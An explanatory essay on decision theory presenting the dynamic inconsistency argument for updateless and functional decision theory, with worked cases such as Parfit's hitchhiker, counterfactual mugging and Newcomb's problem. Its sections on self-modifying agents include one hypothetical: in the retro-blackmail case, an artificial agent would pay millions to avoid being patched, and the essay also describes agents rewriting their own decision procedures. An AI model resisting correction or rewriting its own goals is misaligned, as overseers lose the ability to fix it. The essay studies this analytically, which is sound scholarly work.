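# The dynamic inconsistency argument for updateless decision theory

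## The argument and the two cases behind it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The dynamic inconsistency argument is an objection to the two leading theories, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory. It starts from cases in which an agent following either theory would pay in advance to bind itself to an act, yet would refuse the act if it were still free to choose when the time came. Proponents regard this as a defect in the theories and conclude that a rational agent should act on the plan it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, adopts that conclusion as its decision rule.

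Both older theories rank acts by expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as evidence and picks the act he would be most pleased to learn he had performed. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes both rules with A for the act and U for utility. EDT selects the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility given that the agent does a. CDT selects the act a that maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. The two rules give different advice where an act is a sign of something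 it does not cause, and Sjölander finds no consensus on which is right.

That quarrel matters little for the present argument because followers of both theories update. An agent that updates revises its probabilities on what it observes and judges its acts by the revised probabilities. The alternative is to judge whole policies by the prior, the probabilities the agent held before the observation. A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make; *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) writes it as a function from observations to actions. An agent that prefers one policy in advance, but foresees that it will not follow it, has a motive to precommit, which means taking a step now to make its later act certain or nearly so. Such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, because it ranks one plan highest in advance and rejects part of it when the time comes, with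 no change in what it values.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The older of the two cases comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and offers her a great reward to take him home, which he can pay only on arrival. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break a promise to pay. The driver can tell, so she doesn't take him, and he spends the night in the desert.

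Parfit considers whether the man could simply decide to keep his promise, since deciding to would get him the ride. Parfit answers that a man cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do, so this man cannot resolve to pay as long as his disposition stays the same.

Later versions raised the stakes and added numbers. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the traveller is dying and values his life at the equivalent of $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and detects lies with 99% accuracy. Her ability need not be supernatural. In an earlier retelling by Yudkowsky, quoted on the page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is the psychologist Paul Ekman, who reads facial microexpressions.

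Let p be the driver's accuracy, the same for travellers who would pay and travellers who would refuse, and let her rescue only those she expects to pay. Count death in the desert as zero and let dollars stand for utility. A traveller with the policy of paying gets the ride with probability p and ends up with $999,000, so his policy is worth 999,000p in advance. A traveller with the policy of refusing gets the ride only if the driver misreads him, so his policy is worth 1,000,000(1 − p). Paying is the better policy when

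999,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p), that is, when p > 1,000/1,999 ≈ 0.5003.

Paying is the better policy even if the driver's predictions are barely more accurate than a coin toss. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) works through the case with an accuracy of 0.7, at which the policy of paying is worth $399,300 more than the policy of refusing. At 0.99, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000, so a traveller who could bind himself to pay before the driver assessed him would spend up to $979,010 for the means to do it.

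Once he is in the city, with nothing binding him to pay, he refuses under CDT because the ride is over and paying would only lose him $1,000. He also refuses under EDT. He already knows that he is in the city, so learning that he pays would tell him only that he is $1,000 poorer. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, neither kind of agent can honestly say in the desert that he would pay, so a competent driver leaves both of them there.

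### Counterfactual mugging

The second case is harder to accept. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presented it on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of updateless theories took place. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega is asking for the $100. Nesov rules out the usual ways around the problem by stipulating that the agent will never meet Omega again and cannot appeal to a parallel world in which the coin landed heads.

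Before the toss the sum is simple. A policy of refusing brings in nothing on either side of the coin. The policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

A risk-neutral agent, one that values a gamble at its average payoff, would therefore give as much as $4,950 to guarantee that it pays on tails. Nesov describes how it might do this by signing a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it turns Omega down. After tails, it then hands over the $100 to avoid the larger loss. Without such a contract, an agent that has seen tails refuses under both CDT and EDT, because it assigns heads a probability of zero and so counts only the $100 loss.

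*Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, states two conditions for this result. For a CDT agent, "in advance" must mean before Omega examines it, because only then can binding itself cause a favourable prediction. The agent must also be sure that it is not a simulation Omega is running to make the prediction. If it thinks it might be one, it may find reasons to pay while still following CDT or EDT.

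### Where the gain goes

Many people who would pay the driver balk at paying Omega. Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* draws the relevant distinction, between all-upside and mixed-upside cases. In all-upside cases, the agent that follows the better policy collects the gain in the same situation in which it decides. In mixed-upside cases, the gain goes to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes are real. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* classes the hitchhiker's case as all-upside and the mugging as mixed. The hitchhiker pays his $1,000 in the same course of events in which he is rescued, whereas the mugged agent loses $100 for the sake of a branch that did not happen.

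The two kinds of case are less distinct than their labels suggest. A commenter under Demski's post objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both, and that the mugging differs because the agent facing Omega exists whatever it does, whereas in an all-upside case the wrong choice can rule out the situation the agent is in. That seems right about the hitchhiker, at least with a perfect driver, because no one who would refuse to pay ever reaches the city. If the driver errs one time in a hundred, a few refusers do reach it, and each is $1,000 better off there than a payer. The cases still differ in who bears the cost. Nearly every traveller who pays has already received far more than he hands over, while no one who pays Omega on tails ever receives anything.

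Demski adds that in mixed-upside cases the claim to a higher expected value depends entirely on the prior. If the agent's prior for heads is q, the policy of paying is worth 10,000q − 100(1 − q), which is positive only when q exceeds about 0.0099. An agent that had thought the coin 99.5% likely to land tails would not have wanted to bind itself to paying. The policy's value also depends on which other predictors the agent might meet. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined a contrary predictor, "No-mega", that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet exactly one of the two, and No-mega with probability r, the policy of paying has the higher expected value only if 4,950(1 − r) > 10,000r, or r is below about 0.33. These points don't affect the case as Nesov states it, where the odds are given. But the mugged agent pays on the basis of probabilities it no longer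 holds, and how much it should be willing to pay depends on them.

### When planning and updating agree

People also use the phrase "dynamic inconsistency" for hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience in which a reward loses value in proportion to its delay. In the example of abramdemski and JoshuaFox, $100 in one week is as good as $200 in two weeks, but $100 in a year looks much worse than $200 in a year and a week. As the dates approach, the preference for the larger sum fades and then reverses, though the person has learned nothing. This inconsistency comes from how the person weighs time. Exponential discounting removes it, because each week of delay then reduces the value by the same fraction. That would not help the hitchhiker or the mugged agent, who want the same things throughout and value $100 no differently as events unfold. Their probabilities change because they observe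 something, which is ordinary and apparently blameless.

That ought to be surprising, since in ordinary problems updating never upsets a good plan. Suppose that the chance of each observation o is fixed, and that what the agent gets after o depends only on the state of the world and on what it does there. Then the value of a policy π in advance is a sum with one term for each observation:

V(π) = Σ P(o) × E[u(π(o)) | o].

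Here P(o) is the prior probability of the observation, and the expectation is the average utility of the act π(o) once the agent has updated on o. Each act appears in only one term, so the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. An updating agent maximises the term for o when it observes o. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this decomposition in a proof about statistical rules: if the best plan prescribed inferior acts after some set of observations with positive probability, replacing them with better ones would raise the total, so the plan would not have been best.

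Economists rely on this agreement. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for updating by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* states that in the standard setting dynamic consistency and Bayesian updating imply each other, so an agent who means to keep to its plans has to update by that rule. Ghirardato (2002) proved this from axioms about preference in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*.

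The agreement holds only if no outcome depends on what the agent would do after a different observation, and a predictor breaks this condition. In the mugging, what the agent would do after tails also determines its payoff after heads, so the same act appears in both terms of the sum. The planner adds the terms and gets $4,950 for paying. The updating agent considers only the tails term, where refusing gives $0 and paying gives −$100. In the desert, whether the driver leaves a man behind depends on what the man would do in a city he may never see. The economists' justification for updating therefore does not extend to these cases, and a defender of CDT or EDT who still wants to update in them needs another reason.

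### The four premises

With the cases in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. In advance, an agent who follows the theory ranks the policy of paying highest.
2. When the time comes, the same agent, still following the theory, refuses to pay.
3. So the agent would, if it could, give something up in advance to bind itself or to replace the theory it follows.
4. A theory whose followers would pay to replace it is not the right theory of rational choice.

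The calculations above establish (1) and (2) for CDT and EDT, given the conditions on timing and simulation. Premise (3) adds that the agent sees the case coming and can bind itself, losing less by doing so than it stands to gain. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares expects any sufficiently powerful intelligence built on CDT to soon rewrite itself to stop using CDT. Few people contest this step. According to the wiki entry, people generally agree that an agent able to precommit to paying Omega should do so, and disagree about an agent that did not precommit.

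That dispute is about premise (4). It is the only one of the four premises about what rationality is, and a causal decision theorist can accept the other three, including all their figures, without giving up the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise (4) by saying that we should expect the correct theory "to endorse its own use". Demski and colleagues say, more cautiously, that a theory that recommends switching to another is "in some sense inconsistent". Parfit, who invented the first case, rejected the corresponding inference about the theory he was examining, on which the rational act is the one that is best for oneself. He held that this theory can tell the man in the desert to make himself trustworthy and still count it irrational for him to pay.

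The premises don't depend on where the gain goes, so they apply to Omega's $100 exactly as they apply to the driver's $1,000. Another commenter on Demski's post argued that if an agent is offered the chance today to become one that will pay Omega tomorrow, it should accept on ordinary expected utility grounds. Anyone who would pay the driver but finds paying Omega absurd must either give up one of those judgements or find a reason for paying the driver that does not rest on (4).

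## Keeping causal decision theory and binding oneself in advance

A follower of CDT who foresees trouble with a predictor can bind themselves in advance without abandoning the theory. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take either a second, opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and otherwise left it empty. Under CDT the agent takes both, because the contents are already settled and taking both adds $1,000 either way. Yet the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit, before the prediction, to taking only the opaque box should do so. Such a commitment, he says, turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. The later self then has no decision to make, so CDT cannot lead it to take both boxes.

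On this view, premises (1) to (3) describe CDT working properly. CDT does not need to be replaced, because an agent that follows it will modify itself whenever doing so is worthwhile. How much this helps depends on what the agent would turn itself into.

### Reflective stability

A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent following it would not choose to replace it with another. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit Skyrms (1982) with observing that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. They take the term "self-recommending" from Skyrms and Meacham (2010) for a theory that recommends itself when applied to that problem. CDT does not recommend itself, because its followers would pay for the chance to precommit, a point for which Soares and Fallenstein cite Burgess (2004). Burgess did not abandon CDT over this. Yudkowsky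 and Soares count Burgess among the causal decision theorists who think it is rational to be inconsistent over time.

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) turns the idea into a test. A theory is self-recommending if it counts itself among the permissible choices of theory, and self-undermining if it does not. If a self-undermining theory were correct, all its verdicts about what is permissible would be true, including the verdict that using it is impermissible. But it cannot be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all true, at least for an agent who has no trouble computing them, so the theory is not correct. Passing the test does little to show that a theory is correct, since a theory that permits everything also permits itself.

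Pettigrew shows that Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which the state of the world does not depend on the agent's choice, passes the test. In this version, the value of adopting a theory is the average, over the problems the agent might face, of the expected utility of the option the theory selects in each. A theory that selects the best option in every problem must have the best average. Pettigrew leaves the causal and evidential versions to future work, and the proof does not carry over to problems with predictors. Predictors respond to which theory the agent uses, so adopting a theory changes the problems the agent faces as well as the options it selects.

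A decision theory can undermine itself even without predictors. One risk-averse rule squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so it values an even chance of 3 or nothing at 0.75, less than a certain 1. Pettigrew used this rule to evaluate its less risk-averse variants over a random spread of future problems, and many scored higher than the rule itself. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) claim only that such theories undermine themselves under some kinds of uncertainty about which decisions lie ahead. The claim that CDT undermines itself needs the same qualification, because an agent certain that nobody will ever predict or copy it has no reason to give CDT up.

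### An agent about to meet its copy

Soares and Fallenstein examine CDT's instability in a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the agent thinks its copy will cooperate with probability p, under CDT cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both defect and each gets 1.

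Now suppose the agent can rewrite its own program at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each of the two can rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4. The copy inherits any rewrite made at time 1, so becoming a cooperator then yields a payoff of 2, while staying the same yields 1. An agent following CDT therefore rewrites itself at time 1.

If the agent misses that chance, a rewrite at time 3 affects only its own program, and the agent takes its copy's action as given. It again compares 2p with 2p + 1, so it leaves its program alone. Its copy reasons identically, and they both defect.

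The agent wants the same thing at time 3 as at time 1 and differs only in what it treats as open to its influence. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences, together with its method of working out what each act would lead to, its "optimization target", and say that this target drifts under CDT. A rewrite at time 1 must stop the drift as well as change the move. An agent that became a cooperator but still used CDT to make decisions about its own program would change back at time 3, since a defector facing a cooperating copy gets 3 instead of 2.

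Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate even with an inexact copy that makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. Cooperating then has an average payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.2 for defecting. The two averages are equal when the choices match 75% of the time.

### Son of CDT

According to Soares and Fallenstein, if an agent following CDT at time t could adopt any decision procedure, it would make itself act from then on in whatever way is best by the causal calculation it makes at t. Participants in the debate usually call this procedure "Son of CDT".

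Suppose an agent can rewrite itself on Monday and expects to face Newcomb's problem on Friday. If the predictor will scan the agent on Tuesday, Monday's rewrite can cause a favourable prediction. With an accurate predictor, a successor that takes one box gets $1,000,000 and one that takes both gets $1,000, so the agent makes itself a one-boxer. If the predictor scanned the agent only on Sunday, the rewrite cannot change what is in the opaque box. If q is the probability that this box is full, a one-boxing successor has an expected payoff of $1,000,000q and a two-boxing successor has one of $1,000,000q + $1,000. The agent therefore builds a successor that will take both boxes. An accurate predictor could work this out from Sunday's scan, so the opaque box is empty.

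The agent designs its successor around only those predictions that the rewrite can causally influence, and timing matters only because causes come before effects. A rewrite on Monday cannot affect a forecast made on Wednesday from a scan taken on Sunday. The successor, Son of CDT, also keeps the probabilities that the agent held on Monday, so it is updateless only about what it learns after the rewrite. If the agent rewrites itself before Omega examines it and before the coin lands, its successor will pay the $100 on tails. If the agent has already seen tails, its successor will refuse.

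Some participants doubt this derivation because they expect an agent that cares only about results to build a fully updateless successor, since updateless agents do better against predictors. In the Sunday case, though, such a successor does better only if the predictor looks again after the rewrite, and then the prediction no longer rests on old data. A sounder objection seems to be that the derivation assumes other parties respond only to what the agent does or would do. If a rich eccentric rewarded agents for choosing whichever option came first in the alphabet, a CDT agent might make itself choose that way. So the kind of agent it becomes depends partly on whom it expects to meet.

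### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem that this successor would not fix. A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict its behaviour from its source code has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. The researcher releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is released, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

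A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code easily avoids the blackmail. It rewrites itself to refuse, and the researcher reads the new code and does not release the virus. In retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the original code. The agent knows this and can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides what to do. The researcher knows the agent can do so, and uses the original code to predict whether it will.

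It would be best for the agent to be the kind that makes itself refuse, since the researcher would then leave it alone. Under CDT, however, the agent takes the researcher's forecast as given and considers two possibilities:

- If the researcher expects refusal, no virus comes, and the rewrite gains nothing.
- If the researcher expects payment, the virus comes anyway, and the rewrite turns a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million.

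The rewrite never helps and may cost $50 million, so the agent declines it. The researcher has worked this out, and so releases the virus and collects the money.

The agent would even pay to avoid being patched. If it assigns probability d to the researcher expecting payment, being patched costs it $50d million on average. Soares and Fallenstein note that d can consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. The agent would then pay $49 million to stay unpatched, since that plus the $100 million ransom is still less than $150 million.

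For Soares and Fallenstein, this answers the practical question of whether AI designers could leave decision theory to a self-improving system and let it correct its own mistakes. A system that started with CDT would correct many of its mistakes but leave this one in place, and would be right to do so by its own standards.

Retro-blackmail also shows a limit of the dynamic inconsistency argument, because the CDT agent in it is consistent. Throughout its existence, the agent prefers paying to refusing once the virus is out, and it prefers to stay as it is. Premise (1) is therefore false of this agent, and the argument does not apply to it. A critic can still object that the agent loses $100 million that a different agent would have kept, but that objection is about results and needs its own defence. The critic could also move the advance standpoint back to before the agent existed, when its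 designer could have written different code. But the preference would then be the designer's, and the argument was supposed to use the agent's own preferences to criticise its theory.

So premises (1) to (3) support replacing CDT, but only with Son of CDT. An agent that has become Son of CDT does not want to change again, so it passes the test in premise (4). Son of CDT would be an odd theory of rational choice, since it might require two agents with the same beliefs and aims to act differently because one rewrote itself on Monday and the other on Wednesday. That is a reason to reject it, but a separate one from dynamic inconsistency. Choosing policies is also not enough to reach the updateless verdict. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a version of CDT that selects policies instead of acts still pays in retro-blackmail. To refuse, an agent must also treat the researcher's forecast as logically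 dependent on its own decision.

### How exposed the successor would be

Critics of CDT argue that the weakness extends well beyond cases of stolen code. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder refuses any offer below $9.99, having worked out that a CDT proposer would give in. The proposer offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. Even if it could build a tougher successor beforehand, it would see no reason to, because it treats the responder's policy as fixed whatever it builds, and a successor that offered less would get nothing. So it builds one that gives in, as the responder expected.

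Defenders reply that an agent with enough foresight will rewrite itself before any such opponent exists. If the opponent will form its policy by examining the successor, building a tough successor causes the opponent to adopt a milder policy, so the CDT agent has good reason to build one. Critics answer that the opponent can work out from the original program what successor it would build, without examining the successor itself.

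That answer works only if the opponent knows where the successor came from. An agent that foresees the danger could hide its origins or leave the opponent unsure of them. Defenders also ask which agents count as descendants of CDT. If an opponent exploits every agent that a causal decision theorist had some part in making, it will exploit a great many agents, including some built by people with no interest in CDT. If it spares some kind of agent, a CDT agent can build one of that kind.

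Both sides can accept the retro-blackmail calculation. They disagree about how often someone would have reliable information about the agent from before the rewrite and would act on it while disregarding everything since. Such cases look rare for human beings. They are easier to imagine for a program whose original code is archived, though they would pose little risk to a program that secured its position before any rival appeared. The case reveals a real weakness but doesn't show that it would do much harm.

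### The agent that may be a simulation

Another defence of CDT denies premise (2). It holds that a CDT agent with sensible beliefs would often do as the best policy requires without having bound itself. A predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent, and the simulation would not know that it was one. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes should then allow that it may be the simulation, in which case its choice does cause the real box to be full or empty. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the calculation for an agent that thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Taking one box is better by

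½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Causal decision theory favours taking one box if the agent thinks there is more than about a one in a thousand chance that it is being simulated, provided that the simulated agent cares about what the real agent receives.

The same reasoning applies to the mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent and showing the simulation tails. An agent that sees tails then can't be sure how the coin landed, because it may be the real agent after tails or the simulated agent after heads. If it gives each possibility a credence of one half, paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as before the toss, so the agent pays.

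This defence can work even in retro-blackmail, where self-modification otherwise fails, if the researcher forecasts by simulating the agent. Patching itself would save the agent $100 million if it is the simulation and cost it at most $50 million if it is real, so it accepts the patch if its credence in being simulated is above one third.

An imperfect predictor makes it harder to settle what the agent should believe. Cooper and colleagues consider one that is right 75% of the time, so the expected value in advance is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. They model it as a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. "Halfing" gives heads and tails equal credence and then splits the credence in tails equally between the real agent and the simulated one, so the agent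 has a one-quarter chance of being the simulation. "Thirding" divides credence in proportion to the expected number of agents in each position, which makes that chance one third.

Both answers favour one-boxing at these stakes, but they can give different recommendations at others. If the prize in the opaque box is $2,500 instead of $1,000,000, one-boxing is worth $1,875 in advance and two-boxing $1,625. A thirder using CDT finds one-boxing better by about $167, and so follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. A halfer using CDT finds one-boxing worse by $125 and takes both boxes.

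Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already proved that, with thirding, CDT always permits the policy that is best in advance when the only things that depend on the agent's policy are exact copies of the agent. CDT permits a policy in this sense if an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain from departing from it on one occasion. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and to other agents who only resemble the decider. If their behaviour varies smoothly with the probabilities in the agent's policy (if the function relating them is differentiable), some way of assigning self-locating beliefs makes the best policy permissible under CDT. If the function is only continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate the problem, and policies that CDT permits in the models approach the best ones.

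One of their examples shows that a decision theory can permit the best policy without requiring it. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora's choices resemble Dorothea's as closely as if, on each occasion, Theodora simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it with probability 1/6. With six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, Dorothea has credence 6/7 that she is simulated.

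Her best policy in advance is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19, and CDT permits it. CDT also permits her to always defect, which is worth about 2.08, and to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy she could have. It permits her to always defect because one simulated Dorothea who switches cannot change a majority of three. If she expects all the others to defect, cooperating gains her nothing when she is simulated and lowers her payoff by 2 when she is real. So a CDT agent with the right beliefs may still not get the benefit of the best policy.

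Cooper and colleagues prove that when others' behaviour can jump abruptly as the agent's policy changes, there is a problem whose single best policy CDT does not permit under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. Both conditions are hard to object to. The first is that the agent gives some credence to being an exact copy of itself wherever one might exist, and treats its act as making the copy more likely to act the same way. The second is that the agent gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising under its policy.

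The defence also requires some strange beliefs when nobody runs a simulation. Parfit's driver looks at a man's face and guesses whether he will pay. For paying her to be rational under CDT, the man, now in the city, must have a credence of at least about one in a thousand that he is that guess, still in the desert, with his rescue undecided. Cooper and colleagues suggest that he might have this credence because whether he should identify with something may depend only on how it behaves. A prediction certain to match his act would then deserve the same treatment as a copy. They also construct a theory of self-locating belief without simulations, which weights each predictor or twin by how strongly its behaviour responds to the agent's policy. But they describe themselves as looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, and a traveller trying to work out where he is has reason to want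 a different kind of evidence.

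## The case for acting on the best policy

An agent that always acted on the best policy would not need contracts, rewrites or unusual beliefs about where it is. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory all aim at such an agent. They draw on two easily confused ideas: choosing policies by the prior, and taking logical dependence into account. Two processes are logically dependent when their outputs must match because they compute the same thing, though neither causes the other. An agent can adopt either idea without the other, and the dynamic inconsistency argument mainly concerns the first.

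### From timeless to updateless

Yudkowsky outlined timeless decision theory in LessWrong posts in 2009 and in a paper in 2010. A timeless agent chooses as if it were settling the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation runs. Facing an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it compares the outcome where both cooperate with the outcome where both defect, and cooperates. The theory does not help with counterfactual mugging, because a timeless agent still updates when it sees tails. Yudkowsky said in 2009 that he had no general theory on which the agent should pay. Nesov, who had posed the problem, said he would not want to become a timeless agent. He argued that such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself as an updateless one, just as a CDT agent would have reason to rewrite itself as a timeless one.

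Wei Dai doubted that Yudkowsky would publish the theory soon, so he proposed an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He treats the agent as a program S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is another program, or a list of candidate programs, that calls S at various points. For each possible Y, S estimates how those programs would run if it returned Y on input X, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. Dai left the estimating to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called its workings an open problem. S never lowers the probability of a world because of what it has observed. A world that never calls S with input X, and does not otherwise depend on the output, adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option, so it does not affect the choice.

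Dai wrote the mugging as a short program. With the coin labelled as in Nesov's version, the agent starts with $100. On tails, the program calls S and deducts $100 if S returns "give". On heads, it runs Omega's prediction routine and adds $10,000 if the routine forecasts that S would give on tails. Both branches depend on what S returns for the input "tails", so S counts both even after receiving that input. With a perfect predictor, the values are:

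- give: ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050
- refuse: ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100

The difference is the $4,950 that an agent would have paid in advance to bind itself. Omega's predictions do not have to be perfect, because giving is the better output as long as it raises the chance of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point.

The same algorithm learns from experience in ordinary problems. In Dai's example, the agent sees balls drawn one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Before each draw it states a probability of red, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. After one red ball, the best output is 4/9, the same answer an updating agent would give.

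### The 2010 correction

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, picks the best response to one input at a time. In 2010 he found a problem it could not reliably solve. Someone copies an agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose option A or option B without communicating, and they win a prize only if they choose differently. The copy that sees 1 chooses only the program's output for input 1, but which option is better depends on the output for input 2. The other copy is in the same position. If each copy expects the other to reason as it does and choose the same option, it expects to win nothing whichever option it picks.

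The corrected version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the quantity it maximises:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all E.

E is a list of histories, one for each world program. M(f, E) is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that the programs would run that way if the agent implemented f, and U(E) is the utility of those histories. The agent finds the best mapping, f*, before looking at its input X, then returns f*(X). In the problem with the numbers, two of the four mappings win, one giving A for 1 and B for 2, and the other giving the reverse. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, and each returns the output for its own number.

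Some defenders of the first version replied that the copies would choose differently anyway, given a suitable mathematical intuition. Critics answered that this just puts the solution in the part of the theory that nobody has explained.

Demski and colleagues show that a UDT 1.0 agent can also end up with a poor outcome when a better one is available. They offer an agent a red and a green button, erase its memory, tell it that this is now the second round, and ask again. Pressing green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. A UDT 1.0 agent will press red if it thinks it more than two-thirds likely that its choice in the other round is red. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and presses green.

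### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares describe functional decision theory (FDT) by analogy with CDT. A CDT agent considers what would follow if its physical act were different, whereas an FDT agent considers what would follow if its decision function had a different output. The FDT agent lets everything that depends on that output vary, including earlier forecasts. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and a predictor with a good model of an agent is related to that agent in a similar way.

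Correlation alone does not count as dependence. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky imagined offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one not to smoke. The agent would accept the first if it took effect before the prediction, but decline the second because not smoking would not affect the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the prediction depends on the agent's choice but the lesion does not, so FDT agents take one box and smoke.

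Here FDT resembles the timeless theory, which also started from CDT. Dai's theory instead judges consequences much as EDT does, according to abramdemski and JoshuaFox. FDT and Dai's theory handle observations the same way. An FDT agent that observes x uses x only to identify which output of its function it is choosing, and does not discard the possibilities that x rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, as in Dai's correction.

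*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes the two ideas. One of its test cases is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that would take both boxes averages $11,000, while an agent bound to leave the $1,000 whenever the second box is full averages $990,010. Yet an agent following either CDT or EDT takes both boxes when it sees that the second is full.

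To act as it would have bound itself to act, the agent must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on what it sees. If it compares policies but still conditions on what it sees, it evaluates every policy on the assumption that the $1,000,000 is already there, and taking both boxes still comes out $1,000 ahead.

MacDermott and colleagues combine this choice about updating with three views of what depends on a decision, which gives six theories.

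| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

All three updateless theories leave the $1,000 in the transparent case, whatever their view of dependence. Logical dependence matters in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where an updateless CDT agent still defects because its policy does not cause its copy's policy.

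Philosophers have developed related views, most of which do not use logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues cite David Gauthier (1994) and Christopher Meacham (2010) for the proposal that agents should select the best policy. Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory has causal and evidential versions. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. In *Reflective choice* (2025), he considers agents who foresee changes in their own beliefs or desires. He argues that optimising a plan in advance is not an adequate general response, and that an agent also needs a view of which changes would be favourable. This seems to allow an agent to prefer its later standpoint to its earlier one.

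### The arguments for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding oneself takes foresight and often money, while an agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act gets the same results without either. They also argue that an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, which an FDT agent has no use for, although economists generally hold that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something.

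A causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to bind oneself and still deny that it is rational to pay later. Yudkowsky and Soares partly anticipate this objection. They say that both arguments get their force from a third argument, that FDT agents end up with more utility.

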